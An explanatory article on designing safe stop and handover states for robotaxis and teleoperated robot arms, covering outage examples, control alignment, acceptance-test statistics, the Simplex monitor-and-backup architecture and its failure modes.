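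More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a system malfunction. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

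Each car had stopped, which designers usually treat as a safe state, but a stopped car in a fast lane is safe only briefly. Even in slow traffic, a car can't wait indefinitely. In July 2026, idling Waymos ran out of charge in holiday gridlock in San Francisco and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). The definition of a stopped handover state should therefore include where the car stands, how much charge it has left and how soon a person can reach it.

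### Lining up the controls of a robot arm

Remote operators of robot arms have to match their controls to the robot's position before they take over. In one common arrangement, the operator moves a small "leader" arm and the robot copies its joint angles. Suppose a neural network is controlling the robot, and the robot's elbow is at 90 degrees while the leader's is at 60. If the operator takes over then, the robot's elbow swings 30 degrees as fast as its motors allow.

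Designers can put motors in the leader arm so that it follows the robot while the network is in control. When the robot needs help, it stops and holds its position. The operator takes hold of the leader arm, which is already in the same pose, and presses a switch to start moving the robot. If the leader has no motors, the system can show the operator both poses and block the transfer until they match within a few degrees.

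A cheaper method copies only the changes that the operator makes after the transfer:

robot's angle = robot's angle at transfer + change in leader's angle

This removes the jump, but the two arms stay 30 degrees apart. The operator has to allow for the difference, and the leader may reach the end of its travel before the robot does.

The operator's grip has to match the robot's at handover, just as the joint positions do. If the robot is holding a glass and the operator's hand is open, the robot will drop the glass even if the arm is perfectly aligned. The system can keep the robot's fingers closed until the operator has squeezed the control to match.

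### An acceptance test

Before a machine goes into service, its designers should test whether it reaches the handover state. They write down the acceptable region and a time limit. For a car, this might be "stationary on the hard shoulder, with hazard lights on and at least 5 metres clear ahead, within 30 seconds". They then run the machine from starting states like those expected in service, interrupt it at different moments and record where it ends up. Any run that ends outside the region or takes too long is a miss.

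If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 3,000, p is about 0.1%, which matches the 3/n rule for human takeovers. A test can also allow a few misses if it is longer:

| Misses allowed | Runs needed for an upper bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
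| 2 | 6,300 |

The designers have to choose the row before they start. The calculation no longer holds if they extend the test each time they see a miss, or if they make a trivial change after each failure and try again. A machine that misses once in 1,000 runs on average has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

The machine's true miss rate has to be far below the limit for it to pass the 3,000-run test reliably. At 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it still fails about a quarter of the time.

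Independent runs are hard to achieve. Suppose a team does 100 runs on each of 30 evenings, and success depends almost entirely on the weather. The test then has closer to 30 independent results than 3,000, and the upper bound is almost 10%. The runs must also be representative, and designers should test rare conditions such as strong glare separately and with more runs.

The count of runs must restart after a software update, because the earlier runs tested a different controller and retraining can have unintended effects. It must also restart when the car moves to a new city, because the earlier runs don't represent conditions there. Waymo's expansion to 15 American cities has put its cars in situations they have no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

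The Simplex architecture can save much of this work. If the monitor, the switch and the backup controller have not changed, the evidence that they reach a safe stop from anywhere inside the boundary still applies, whatever the new network does. ASTM lists easier updates after certification as one of the benefits. The designers still have to measure how often and where the new network triggers a stop, because an update that makes a car stop twice as often may be unacceptable even if every stop is perfect.

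### Unsafe stops, bad sensors and frequent switching

The main weakness of the method is that the steady state itself may be dangerous, as the cars in Wuhan show. Designers can provide several backup states and rank them by risk. A car might try to reach the next exit, then the hard shoulder, and stop in its lane only if it can reach neither. But the safer options take longer and need more working equipment, and the fault that caused the stop may have made them impossible.

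The method also fails if the monitor's data about its surroundings is wrong. The original Simplex design protects a machine only against faults in its main controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, so the monitor and backup controller have to work correctly. If glare hides a parked car from cameras that the network and the monitor share, the monitor will correctly calculate a braking distance, but to the wrong object. A separate sensor such as radar would help here too. The monitor can also check whether its measurements agree. For example, a gap that shrinks by 10 metres in a second does not fit a closing speed of 2 m/s.

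Near the boundary, control may pass between the backup controller and the network several times a second, as the backup moves the machine slightly back inside and the network pushes it out again. One of the four systems in Dunlap and Hibbard's docking comparison behaved this way. Such chattering wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers. A latch prevents it, but then every false alarm leads to a full stop and perhaps a call to an operator. Designers can instead let the network resume only when the machine is well inside the boundary. A smoother alternative changes the network's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. In the same comparison, this took about three times as much computing as the simplest switch. It also leaves the network in control, so it does not produce a handover state on its own.

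A cautious boundary makes false alarms more common, and people may respond by turning the protection off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn off the F-16's ground-collision system. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained in which it could still avoid the ground. By then an alert pilot would already have acted, so the system would rarely interrupt one. A robotaxi company could similarly base its boundary on where experienced drivers would brake, as long as the car can still stop from that point.
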